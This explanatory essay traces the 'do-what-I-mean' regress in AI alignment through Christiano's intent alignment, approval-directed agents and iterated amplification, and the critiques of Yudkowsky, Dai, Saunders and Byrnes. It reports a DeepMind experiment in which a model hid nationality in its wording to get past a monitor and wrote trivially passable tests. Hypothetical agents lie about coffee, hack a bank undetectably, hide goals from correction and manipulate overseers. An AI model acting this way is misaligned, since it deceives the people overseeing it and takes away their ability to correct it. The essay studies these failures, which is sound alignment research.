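# Whether training and human oversight dissolve or only relocate the do-what-I-mean regress

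## What is the do-what-I-mean regress, and what was proposed against it?

The do-what-I-mean regress is a difficulty in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as their builders and users intend. People leave most of what they want out of their requests. If they try to fix this by telling the machine to do what they meant, somebody has to specify what "meant" covers, and the machine can misread that specification too. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI, argued that a system could learn to follow its operator's intent through training under human oversight, without anyone writing the specification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong and others replied that the difficulty returns within the training, in what the overseer rewards, the choice of training cases, and the goals the system ends up with.

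### From a request to a regress

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, point out that a friend asked for coffee will pour a cup from the pot or buy one. The friend won't bring back a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, though nobody ruled these out. They add that no major benchmark measures whether AI systems can likewise infer what a request leaves unsaid.

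Suppose the listener is a machine that goes only by what its programmers wrote down. They add a rule that it should fetch coffee in the way the speaker would want. This rules out the beans and the theft, provided the machine has the right account of "would want". But if the speaker has resolved to give up caffeine, the rule doesn't settle whether they want the coffee or the decaf they would choose if someone reminded them. So the programmers add another rule that, when a request conflicts with a standing plan, the machine should follow whichever the speaker would endorse on reflection. That leaves open how much reflection is needed and which facts it should start from. After a week of reflection with a persuasive adviser, a person may endorse something that the thirsty speaker would find absurd. Each new rule settles some cases that the earlier ones left open, but it also contains a phrase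 that the machine must interpret before it can apply the rule. The programmers can stop adding rules at any point, but choosing where to stop is also a decision about what the speaker meant, and nothing in the rules shows that the decision is right.

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, shows how widely interpretations of "do what I mean" can vary. The lowest level is a system with no grasp of human intentions. If told to cure cancer, it may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and a human has to veto it. A system one level up has a general notion of human health, so it plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts. Higher levels add a model of what the user believes, then a model of what the user prefers, then the ability to notice when some further fact would change the user's mind. The system at the highest level does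 what the user would have asked for if the user were as intelligent as the system. Every level is a way of doing what someone means, but a patient might be glad of the second and appalled by the last, so somebody has to choose among them.

### Three problems that share the name

The difficulty so far is in interpreting a rule, which we can call the interpretation problem. People who invoke the regress often mean one of two other problems, and solving the interpretation problem can leave both unsolved.

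One is the motivation problem. Even if the machine knows exactly which drink the speaker wants, it still needs something that makes it act on that knowledge. A con artist, for example, understands the victim's wishes very well but isn't motivated to fulfill them.

The other problem is checking. If a person rates the machine's work to keep it on track, the ratings may not reflect what the speaker wants. An auditor can review the ratings, but then the same doubt applies to the auditor. The problem gets worse when the machine is more capable than its checkers.

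The best-known early source, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is mostly about what a rule would have to contain. Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about any specified outcome but takes no instructions in English. The owner's mother is inside a burning building, and the owner sets the pump to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her out. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch adds one more of the owner's judgments about what may happen, and the list grows toward a verdict on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The wish "do what I should wish for" is safe only with a genie that already shares all of the owner's criteria, and such a genie does not need the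 wish.

Readers later took the essay as a prediction that AI systems would struggle to understand human values. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a May 2024 note. He wrote that the complexity of those values matters for what people must get a superintelligence to want, not for what it could predict or understand. So a language model's understanding of "get me coffee" is encouraging evidence that it can interpret instructions, but little evidence about its motivation.

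The distinction was already familiar by 2013 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Some participants argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what its makers meant, so the makers need only program it to act on that. The reply was that programmers have to give an aim to an early, simpler version of the system, before it can work out what they meant, so they cannot rely on the finished system's understanding to specify that aim. The same aim continues to steer later versions. A mature system might understand in detail that its makers regret the aim they gave it, but that understanding would give it no reason to change.

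Much of this argument pictures programmers who install an aim by writing it down. Christiano's proposal starts by dropping that picture.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano later used the more specific name "intent alignment", for example in an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP.

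Christiano models an aligned AI on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. Christiano attributes these mistakes to a lack of knowledge or ability and doesn't think they make the assistant less aligned. By his definition, even an assistant who builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one is still aligned.

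In the essay's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), the claim is false, because H wants oranges and A isn't trying to get them. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), it is true, because A is trying to get whatever H wants and is buying apples only because it believes H wants them. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so this A counts as aligned. Mentioning the oranges would distinguish it from an AI that simply wants to buy apples, because an aligned A would put the apples back. An aligned A would also consider asking H beforehand, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be, though it could misjudge that too.

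This definition leaves A to work out what H wants. The programmers no longer need to know whether H likes oranges, or how much reflection goes into a want, because A will try to find out. But the definition only describes the desired system, and "trying to do what H wants" means nearly the same as "do what I mean". Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. We can't simply infer a system's motives from the objective its training optimized, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and people don't aim at that. Christiano considered "what H wants" to be "even more problematic than 'trying'", and wrote that without more clarity about it, nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants.

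That is a large concession. The same essay leaves it to the AI to work out which thing is right, but treats the meaning of "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem. These positions are consistent if A can start with a rough notion of what H wants, just good enough to begin inquiring, and improve it from there. Much of the later exchange was about whether a rough notion is good enough. The definition also doesn't specify when an AI that is badly wrong about what H wants stops being a mistaken helper and becomes a system with some other goal.

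### Training in place of a written rule

The proposal's force comes from the method of training. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numerical settings. A training procedure, rather than a person, chooses these settings by running the network on examples, scoring the results and shifting the settings toward better scores. The score can measure how closely the network matched a person's demonstration, or it can come from a person's ratings.

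*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides training from ratings into two parts. The first is learning a reward function from the user's feedback, by training a separate model to predict how the user would judge a piece of behaviour. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways this model scores highly.

In the coffee case, an overseer might watch a few hundred attempts and give five points for a poured cup, one for the beans and one for the theft, without writing down why. The reward model then has to score actions nobody rated, such as taking the last cup from a pot that a colleague had just brewed for guests. If it gives this a low score, training has carried over something the overseer knew but never put into words. If it gives a high score, there is no faulty rule to find, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

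This reply to the interpretation problem has merit. The friend who fetches coffee acts from a trained disposition that needs no interpretation before it operates, so the friend doesn't need a rule for reading requests and then another for reading that rule, though the disposition can still be wrong. Christiano's version also narrows what the overseer has to judge. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) describes an approval-directed agent, which learns to choose actions that the overseer would rate highly on seeing them and need not learn human values as a whole.

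### Iterated amplification

Ratings help only where the rater can tell good work from bad. *Supervising strong learners* (2018), which introduced iterated amplification to machine-learning researchers, sorts tasks by where the training signal can come from. A program can score a game, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well, but an unaided person can't demonstrate or evaluate the design of a transit system.

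There is a tradeoff here, which Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, takes as the motivation for the scheme. A system that learns from reward for eventual outcomes may discover strategies no human would think of, but it will be optimizing a proxy for what people care about, and even a nearly right proxy can have a disastrous optimum. A system that learns to imitate a person carries less of that risk, and stays near human ability. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past human ability through steps that each look like imitation. Cotra's example is a personal assistant:

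1. A human, H, trains a first system, A[0], to do the assistant's work as H would do it: writing emails, arranging meetings and so on.
2. H then works with many copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for a recurring meeting, another chooses the client's lunch, another balances the budget, and H puts the results together. This team, written Amplify(H, A[0]), is slower and more expensive than A[0] alone but makes better decisions.
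3. A new system, A[1], learns to reproduce quickly what the whole team would have done. This is distillation.
4. H works with copies of A[1], and the cycle repeats.

Each round produces A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])). The human, H, stays the same while the assistants improve. A reader commenting on Cotra's summary illustrated the growth by supposing that A[0] is useless, each team consists of H and two copies of the latest system, and imitation is perfect. Then A[1] does the work of one person, A[2] of three and A[3] of seven. In general, A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

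Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A network proposes moves, a slow search runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. The analogy clarifies the mechanism, but Go, unlike a personal assistant's work, has a rule that settles who won.

The argument for safety is by induction. If A[0] is aligned, and if amplification and distillation each preserve alignment, then every later system is aligned too. Cotra lists both conditions among those that seem necessary but probably not sufficient, along with the assumption that at least some people, given enough helpers, memory and time, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Small risks compound over many rounds. If each round had an independent one per cent chance of losing alignment, the chance of keeping it through a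 hundred rounds would be about 37 per cent.

Zhu's FAQ answers the worry about a hundred rounds by saying that imitation mainly gets each new system started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from the amplified team and from corrigibility. The team rates the new system on many tasks and questions it about its reasoning. Corrigibility is a disposition to keep the operator informed and in control, which would lead the system to welcome correction. The full proposal therefore depends on the checking problem having a solution. The early experiments could not show whether it has one, because they used an algorithm in place of the human. OpenAI reported that it did this because a real person would have complicated a first test.

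### The exchange in dates

The argument ran mostly through forum posts and their comment threads, and the main pieces came within four months.

- **8 March 2018.** Christiano, in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), offers $10,000 for the best evidence that the approach is doomed. Half of the money later goes to Dai.
- **16 March 2018.** Yudkowsky writes a memo on the approach, arguing among other things that aligned parts need not add up to an aligned whole. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publishes it in May with Christiano's replies set between the paragraphs.
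- **7 April 2018.** Christiano publishes the definition of alignment.
- **April 2018.** Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), argues that an overseer who sees a task only in small pieces can't apply much of what people know about meaning and helpfulness. This is the post that wins the $5,000.
- **10 April 2018.** Armstrong, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), argues that an AI can't keep a person in control, in any strong sense, without first working out most of that person's values.
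- **1 July 2018.** Zhu's FAQ appears. Christiano endorses it as a reasonable account of the plan.
- **October and November 2018.** The papers on iterated amplification and on reward modeling come out.
- **2019.** The threads go on. One in September compares the various iterative schemes, another in November bears the title "The Value Definition Problem", and Yudkowsky's memo is still drawing comments in December.

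### Dissolved, relocated or reduced

An answer to the regress can have one of three results, depending on what unverified choices about intent remain. A choice is unverified if a person or system decides what the operator wants and nobody has checked that the decision is correct. The answer *dissolves* the regress if no such choice remains anywhere, *relocates* it if one remains somewhere other than in the written instruction, and *reduces* it if what remains is easier to get right than what it replaced.

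The overseer who rates coffee deliveries has written no rule, but someone chose that overseer and which attempts to show them, and the reward model scored the case of the colleague's pot in a way nobody chose. If nobody has checked these steps, the regress has moved to them. It may also have shrunk, since most people can recognize a bad delivery much more easily than they can define one. Moving it could equally make the problem worse, because anyone can read a written rule and look for flaws, while the settings of a neural network are very hard to read.

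Christiano did not claim to dissolve the regress. In a closing comment on the memo that MIRI published, he called Yudkowsky's objections legitimate difficulties, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of them, and maintained that rival approaches would face them too. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary of a 2019 interview, describes much the same disagreement. Researchers at MIRI thought that the proposals only obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while Christiano was not yet convinced that there was a deep core difficulty to obscure. The dispute is over whether the proposals reduce the difficulty or only relocate it. Settling it requires an observable meaning for "easier to get right", such as fewer mistakes about what people want, or mistakes that somebody catches before they do harm.

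## How could a system learn to follow intent that nobody has written down?

The case for training a system under human oversight, instead of writing it a definition of intent, has five steps. Each invites an objection.

1. People can often tell whether a system did what they meant, even though they can't define it. They are less reliable when the work is long or technical, or when the system has learned what pleases them.
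2. A learning system can take their judgments as examples and predict how they would judge a new case. But more than one rule fits any finite set of examples, and the system may learn the wrong one.
3. It is easy to predict that an operator would object to being deceived or disempowered, compared with the work of planning the deception. Yudkowsky thought this a very anthropocentric notion of easiness. The worry is that the prediction comes easily to humans only because of how humans are built.
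4. More capable systems predict people better, so they make fewer of these mistakes. The same skill would tell a system which deceptions people will fail to notice.
5. So nobody has to write a definition of following intent. This leaves the motivation problem open, because a system can predict an objection perfectly well and go ahead anyway.

The argument depends mostly on the two claims about prediction, both of which Christiano made in *Corrigibility* (2017). Replying there to Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is objectively fairly easy compared with inventing the plan. That seems right for deliberate deception, because a deceiver has to know what the victim believes and where those beliefs are false, which includes knowing that the victim is mistaken. It seems less right for deception that nobody plans. If users reward flattering answers,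 a system can drift into flattery by trial and error without working out that anybody holds a false belief. Christiano also limited the argument mostly to situations like those in training. For other situations, Christiano thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the predictor fail and then train it on them.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues that a system needs only a very rough model of people to avoid the worst outcomes, one good enough for it to know that they strongly disapprove of attempts to kill or manipulate them. A rough model isn't enough to work out what to bring a coffee drinker who has given up caffeine, but a mistake there would only cause a bad night's sleep.

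### How an approval-directed agent chooses

Christiano had described a design along these lines three years earlier, in *Approval directed agents* (2014). It has a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. If Hugh has asked for coffee, Arthur proceeds like this:

1. Arthur considers the actions open to it, such as filling a cup from the pot, walking to the café, or asking Hugh which he would prefer.
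2. For each action, it predicts how good Hugh would call it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.
4. If Hugh enters a rating of his own, for this action or any other, Arthur corrects its predictions. Then it chooses its next action in the same way.

In Christiano's scenario, the real Hugh rarely rates anything. The imagined Hugh can spend hours thinking about each small decision or use a staff of assistants, which the real Hugh can't do. He can also judge finer details. For example, he could rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore instead of its final move.

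Christiano later used the name "act-based agents" for a wider family of designs that serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do now, rather than an estimate of everything the user values. Some of these preferences are about the AI itself. *Corrigibility* explains that such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to, and it needs no special mechanism to make it comply.

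The design also tends to fail mildly. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur just becomes a careless assistant, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, an AI with slightly wrong goals has a reason to hide them, since its users would otherwise correct them.

The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Still, Hugh's task is much easier than working out what he would value after endless reflection. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considered an AI that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, but no more than that, to judge the choice well enough to guide it. This is easy enough when the AI is fetching coffee, but very hard when it knows more chemistry than anyone alive.

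The design has its own regress. Predicting Hugh's approval takes computation, and if Arthur needed approval for every step of it, the computation could never begin. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano answers that the lowest-level steps don't need approval. A program moves a number from one place to another because that is its next instruction. Arthur may likewise follow a rule of thumb without asking whether Hugh would approve, if the designers or the training selected that rule because it leads to actions Hugh approves of. This stops the regress but brings back the checking problem, because somebody has to find out whether the rules of thumb really do lead to such actions.

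### Asking Hugh now or pleasing him later

Arthur's procedure can lead to the opposite action from trying to please Hugh, although the two sound similar. Suppose Hugh asks for coffee from a café with a long queue. If Arthur queues, Hugh will rate the result 0.8, because the coffee comes late. Arthur could instead fill a café cup from the office pot and say it came from the café. Hugh would rate that 1 if he believed the lie and 0 if he saw through it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he sees through it, the expected rating is 0.9, so an agent that maximizes the rating it will later receive tells the lie. An approval-directed agent predicts how Hugh would rate the plan if he considered it now, including the lie. Hugh might give it 0.1, so this agent queues. If the first agent got better at lying, its expected rating would move closer to 1, but Hugh's opinion of the plan wouldn't change.

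In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), alignment researcher Abram Demski compared approval-directed agents with an older remedy for wireheading. An agent that maximizes a reward signal has a reason to seize the mechanism that produces it, a failure known as wireheading. The remedy is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current scoring function. A plan to rewrite the function to always return the top score then scores badly, because it achieves nothing that the current function rewards. Demski called preventing such rewrites the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem appears when the function measures how much a human likes the plan, since the agent can still manipulate the human. Approval-directed agents apply the remedy again, using the human's current judgment in place of the scoring function.

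Steven Byrnes, who studies human motivation in the hope of applying it to AI, returned to the idea in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposed way to build such agents. Byrnes doesn't expect IDA to produce very powerful AI, but he wanted to keep the approval-directed idea and looked for a case where it already works.

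Byrnes's example is pride in one's own honesty. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it. That feels bad, so Alex is unlikely to do it. The admired person doesn't have to exist. Some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, though they can't brainwash the character into approving of them.

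If Byrnes is right about Alex, a capable mind can work this way. But nobody knows how to build an AI that does, and Byrnes restated two problems that Demski had left open.

One problem is that a real person can't do the judging. Byrnes estimates that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so a useful amount of AI labour would probably involve billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would also represent its plans in terms that no person can read. It therefore needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, whose judgments may differ from Hugh's.

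*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives an example of how a learned judge can go wrong. People teach a system to build bridges by showing it situations they have labelled as bridge-building or not. If the system learns to recognize bridge-building from its camera images, it can meet its own criterion by playing a video to the camera. So its designers have it learn a model of the physical world and a test for which situations in that world count as bridge-building. A video now fails the test. But the system could instead learn to test whether a situation is one that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for its training, which fits the labels at least as well. More examples of the same kind don't help, because whatever people label as bridge-building passes both tests.

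Demski suggested also asking people about invented cases, including worlds where nobody is there to label anything. That works only if the system can explain its ideas in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem. A stand-in for Hugh could go wrong in the same way, by learning to predict what he enters on the rating form instead of what he would think if he understood the plan.

The other problem is that Hugh's knowledge is limited. An agent that tries things and keeps whatever works can use ideas that no overseer has had, whereas an approval-directed agent's planning is limited by what its overseer knows. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase. A stand-in for a present-day human would have no idea what such a plan meant, and so couldn't judge it.

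Dai also commented that there seems to be no feedback to correct the imagined approval if it diverges from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the post offered only a clearer view of one piece of the problem, not a plan for alignment.

By July, Byrnes was wary of relying on admiration for a particular person. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that the times Hugh approves of an AI may not all involve honesty, but they all involve Hugh expressing approval. Byrnes also thinks an AI can learn to come across as honest more easily than it can learn to be honest, because how it comes across helps predict how the other person will react. An AI that first learned to come across as honest would be the kind that fills the café cup from the office pot. Byrnes now leans toward starting from a drive of the AI's own, such as a dislike of confusion,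 which might develop into pride in being truthful.

### An experiment with approval given in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have tested a related training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), on language models. They describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can reinforce an early action that corrupts a later evaluation. It maximizes the expected value of rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ and so on, where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA maximizes only rᵢ + Aᵢ, where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system therefore learns only the kind of foresight that makes sense to the overseer.

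In one experiment, a model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. Then it accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

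With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, which got it past the monitor. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone in its decision. With MONA, changing the nationality on an application made almost no difference to the model's performance, which was roughly the best possible without that information. Trial and error was enough to produce the hidden signal, so the comparison with planning a deception doesn't cover every case.

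In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned high rewards in training, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but did better on those held-back tests.

These results support part of the case for approval-directed agents. Changing what training gives credit for can remove the incentive to set up a deception over several steps, even when the overseer couldn't have spotted it. The results are weaker evidence that an overseer's approval can convey what people want. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty in the loan experiment, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the results stayed much the same. The researchers think the model already tended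 not to mention nationality before this training.

MONA can still fail within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later rewards but does have one to influence the approval it is about to receive. Arthur could exploit this by telling Hugh that it plans to "bring coffee in a café cup" and leaving out the rest. The smuggling also returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed model make the loan decision. So the approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, which also excludes good plans that look bad. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be very unlikely to find that move.

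### Trying to help and knowing how

Even with a perfect stand-in for Hugh, Arthur would make some mistakes. An AI can make honest mistakes and still be aligned under Christiano's definition, and Rohin Shah defended the choice to allow for them soon after the definition appeared.

Shah preferred to divide the problem into building an AI that is trying to help and then making it competent enough to succeed. A more common division was to define the behaviour people want and then find a way to obtain it. It is easy to imagine one person trying to help another, but nobody knows how to work out the best behaviour for another person's goals. A powerful system that optimizes for a slightly wrong definition can produce very bad results, whereas Shah expected incompetence to cause mostly small problems. Shah's division also allows for an AI that consults people as it goes along. Shah admitted that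 the division was imprecise and that little research had used it.

Dai thought the division could be useful but objected to treating motivation as the urgent part. Under it, helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation would count as competence, and Dai considered both crucial.

In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai raised a case that tests the division. A user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank undetectably, not knowing that this is against the user's morals.

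Christiano classed the hack as a failure of competence. He thought that a capable AI would probably avoid it, and that the mistake wasn't severe enough to put the AI beyond correction. He would have judged it differently if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. Another participant in the thread attributed the hack to the AI's intent, arguing that the AI had formed an approximate model of the user's morals and optimized for it too hard, when it could have asked a question or chosen a more ordinary plan. Dai doubted that most people would call an AI aligned if it frequently made such mistakes.

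Calling the hack incompetence partly renames the problem. The bank is no better off, and the label doesn't explain how the AI should learn what the user's morals forbid. The definition of alignment no longer includes the interpretation problem, but a competent AI still has to solve it.

But the two diagnoses also predict different behaviour. If the AI didn't know that the user objects to bank robbery, telling it should be enough to stop it. If it knew and concealed the hack, the same warning might only teach it to be more careful. So the distinction is useful to an overseer who can find out which diagnosis is true. Dai's case is hard because the hack is undetectable, so an overseer wouldn't know to give the warning. Even someone who found that the money was missing would have to learn why the AI left no trace. Christiano also relied on the claim that an AI which accepts correction will tend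 to repair its own misunderstandings.

### What somebody still has to write

Arthur works without a written definition of Hugh's intent, but its designers still have to write a lot down. They choose the overseer, word the question he answers, and set how long he has to think. The limit of a few hours was deliberate, since Christiano worried in *Approval directed agents* that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or decide that it was a simulation. With MONA, the designers also decide how much the system may do before someone evaluates it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest amount the overseer can judge accurately.

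Hugh also needs instructions on how to rate actions. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. If the only alternative is a detour, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

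One remedy is for Hugh to rate each outcome by how bad it would be. If he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to the detour, Arthur takes the detour. The 0.995 reflects a judgment about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of death. Someone has to make that judgment, either when writing the instructions or when choosing each rating.

How much the designers must spell out depends on what the AI already understands. In the easiest case Christiano considered, the system could answer questions in ordinary language, so designers could describe the overseer and the question in English. He was less comfortable with a system that had to learn what "approval" meant from labelled examples alone.

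Language models have made something like the easy case possible, and laboratories now use long written statements of intended conduct in training. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Both are written in ordinary prose. The constitution mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants and leaves much to the model's judgment, while the Model Spec sets out, among other things, whose instructions take priority when they conflict. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing doesn't need another document to explain what the words mean. But both its reading of these documents and its inclination to follow them come from training.

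## How much of human intent does the overseer's signal carry?

During training, a system learns what its overseer intends only through the oversight signal, meaning the ratings, demonstrations or rewards the overseer supplies. If the overseer knows something but doesn't express it in the signal, the system has to learn it elsewhere or do without it. The signal also includes the overseer's mistakes. Christiano's critics found gaps at several points, beginning with the questions an overseer asks.

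### The wording of the question

In iterated amplification, each new AI learns partly from the way a person words the smaller questions sent to the assistants. In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Christiano describes a team deciding how to act for a user. The team first asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look sensibly worded, but Christiano thought that together they produce incorrigible behaviour, which undermines the user's ability to stay informed and in control.

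The second question mistakenly treats a guess as settled. Suppose the assistants think there is an 80 per cent chance that the user wants regular coffee and a 20 per cent chance that it's decaf. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the nuisance of asking subtracts 0.05. If the team writes down "wants regular coffee" and chooses the best behaviour on that basis, bringing regular coffee scores 1 and asking first scores 0.95, so it never asks. Christiano recommended asking instead what to do *given* a best guess about the user's values. Bringing regular coffee is then worth only 0.8, because the guess may be wrong, while asking first is still worth 0.95.

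In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the alignment researcher William Saunders argued that an AI with a good enough model of the user may realize that the user would object to the values it is maximizing and would correct it. Because a corrected AI would do worse by those values, the best behaviour by those values may include keeping the user uninformed.

Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them. Christiano replied that the AI also has to represent the values as belonging to the user, or it can't tell what would count as useful information about them. Even then, an AI that works backwards from a goal may arrive at an intermediate step like making sure the human can't stop it, and it has to notice that this step is bad.

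Christiano therefore wanted every small question to include the concern for control. Instead of asking "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?", people should ask for the fastest way to make it corrigibly, or for the fastest way together with its pros and cons, as long as the assistant works these out while it devises the method. The timing plausibly matters because a search for speed alone favours plans that save time by sacrificing other things. An assistant might suggest turning the toaster to its highest setting and disconnecting the smoke alarm so that nobody interrupts. A later reviewer might catch the smoke alarm, but would have to find everything else the plan sacrifices too.

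This guidance is itself a kind of specification. Someone has to tell overseers which question to ask, and "corrigibly" needs as much interpretation as "do what I mean". Dai and Saunders both knew Christiano's work well but had misread the original paragraph, and Dai guessed that more than 80 per cent of its readers had too. Christiano admitted he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible, and suspected that Dai had now misunderstood the correction. The original post had already conceded that an overseer needs to do more than be sensible. Christiano expected the scheme to go well mainly because researchers would make theoretical progress on which kinds of optimization cause trouble.

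Still, the guidance has to do less than define what people want. The same advice works for a user who likes burnt toast and one who can't stand it, and if the AI does keep asking, either of them can correct a wrong guess. The regress shrinks if overseers can agree on what counts as keeping the user in control. The thread gives little reason to expect such agreement, since three specialists struggled to agree on what a single sentence meant.

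### How much of the task the overseer sees

Dai's own objection was that small questions, however well worded, can't convey some of what people know about being helpful. The post compares helping to translating. A bilingual reader can often translate a French sentence at sight without being able to explain how, and can use that knowledge only by looking at the whole sentence. If someone splits the sentence and gives each helper one word, the helper who gets "avocat" can't tell whether it means a lawyer or an avocado. Christiano accepted this limitation. After enough rounds of splitting, the helpers might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

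Dai thought that understanding a request works the same way. To help someone, a person builds a picture of them, uses it to interpret what they said, and weighs the request against their values and their control of the situation. People can't fully explain how they do this. Overseers who see only fragments would therefore take requests too literally. They often wouldn't notice that a request was ambiguous, because people with a shallow understanding of a language tend to miss its ambiguities.

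Splitting up tasks is a security measure. Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more copies of the same person doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. The plan was to show each individual only questions simple enough for people to have tested them for attacks, and to have the team combine the individuals' answers to answer harder questions.

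Christiano measured the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing questions at random would produce Q. One way to produce a question is to think of a larger one and break off a piece, so a piece is simpler than the whole when many different wholes could have led to it. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If each question splits into 16 pieces, the argument works only if someone who sees any one piece has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. This requirement strengthens Dai's point, because the security argument works by removing the context that a helpful person uses to work out what a request means.

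Christiano also estimated that ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds could test about two million in a year, and that people looking for attacks should find them perhaps ten to a thousand times as often as a random search would. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contained no attack, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders calculated that those numbers correspond to between 10 and 38 words of typical English, and a request as simple as "Get me a coffee, but remember I've given up caffeine" already uses ten.

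Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the task as possible, and can use ordinary common sense. But if an attack corrupts one copy of this overseer, that copy can pass it on to the others. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a limited set. A table of its responses to every input in that set could replace it. Saunders concluded that an AI trained this way would not really learn from people how to reason. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn the explicit reasoning. That comes close to the written specification that training was supposed to replace.

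In the comments on Dai's post, Saunders described this as a trade-off in how much overseers see. Overseers who see a lot could produce a competent system that optimizes for bad outcomes, while those who see very little could produce one that means well but isn't competent enough to do good. Saunders didn't know whether any point in between was good enough on both counts.

A limited system might escape the dilemma by learning about helpfulness from outside sources, such as books, recordings and conversations with people, a possibility Dai had anticipated. But it is unclear why anyone would use amplification for that instead of training on those sources directly. The dilemma also applies to the people the system consults, since long conversations might corrupt them and short ones would leave out most of what they know.

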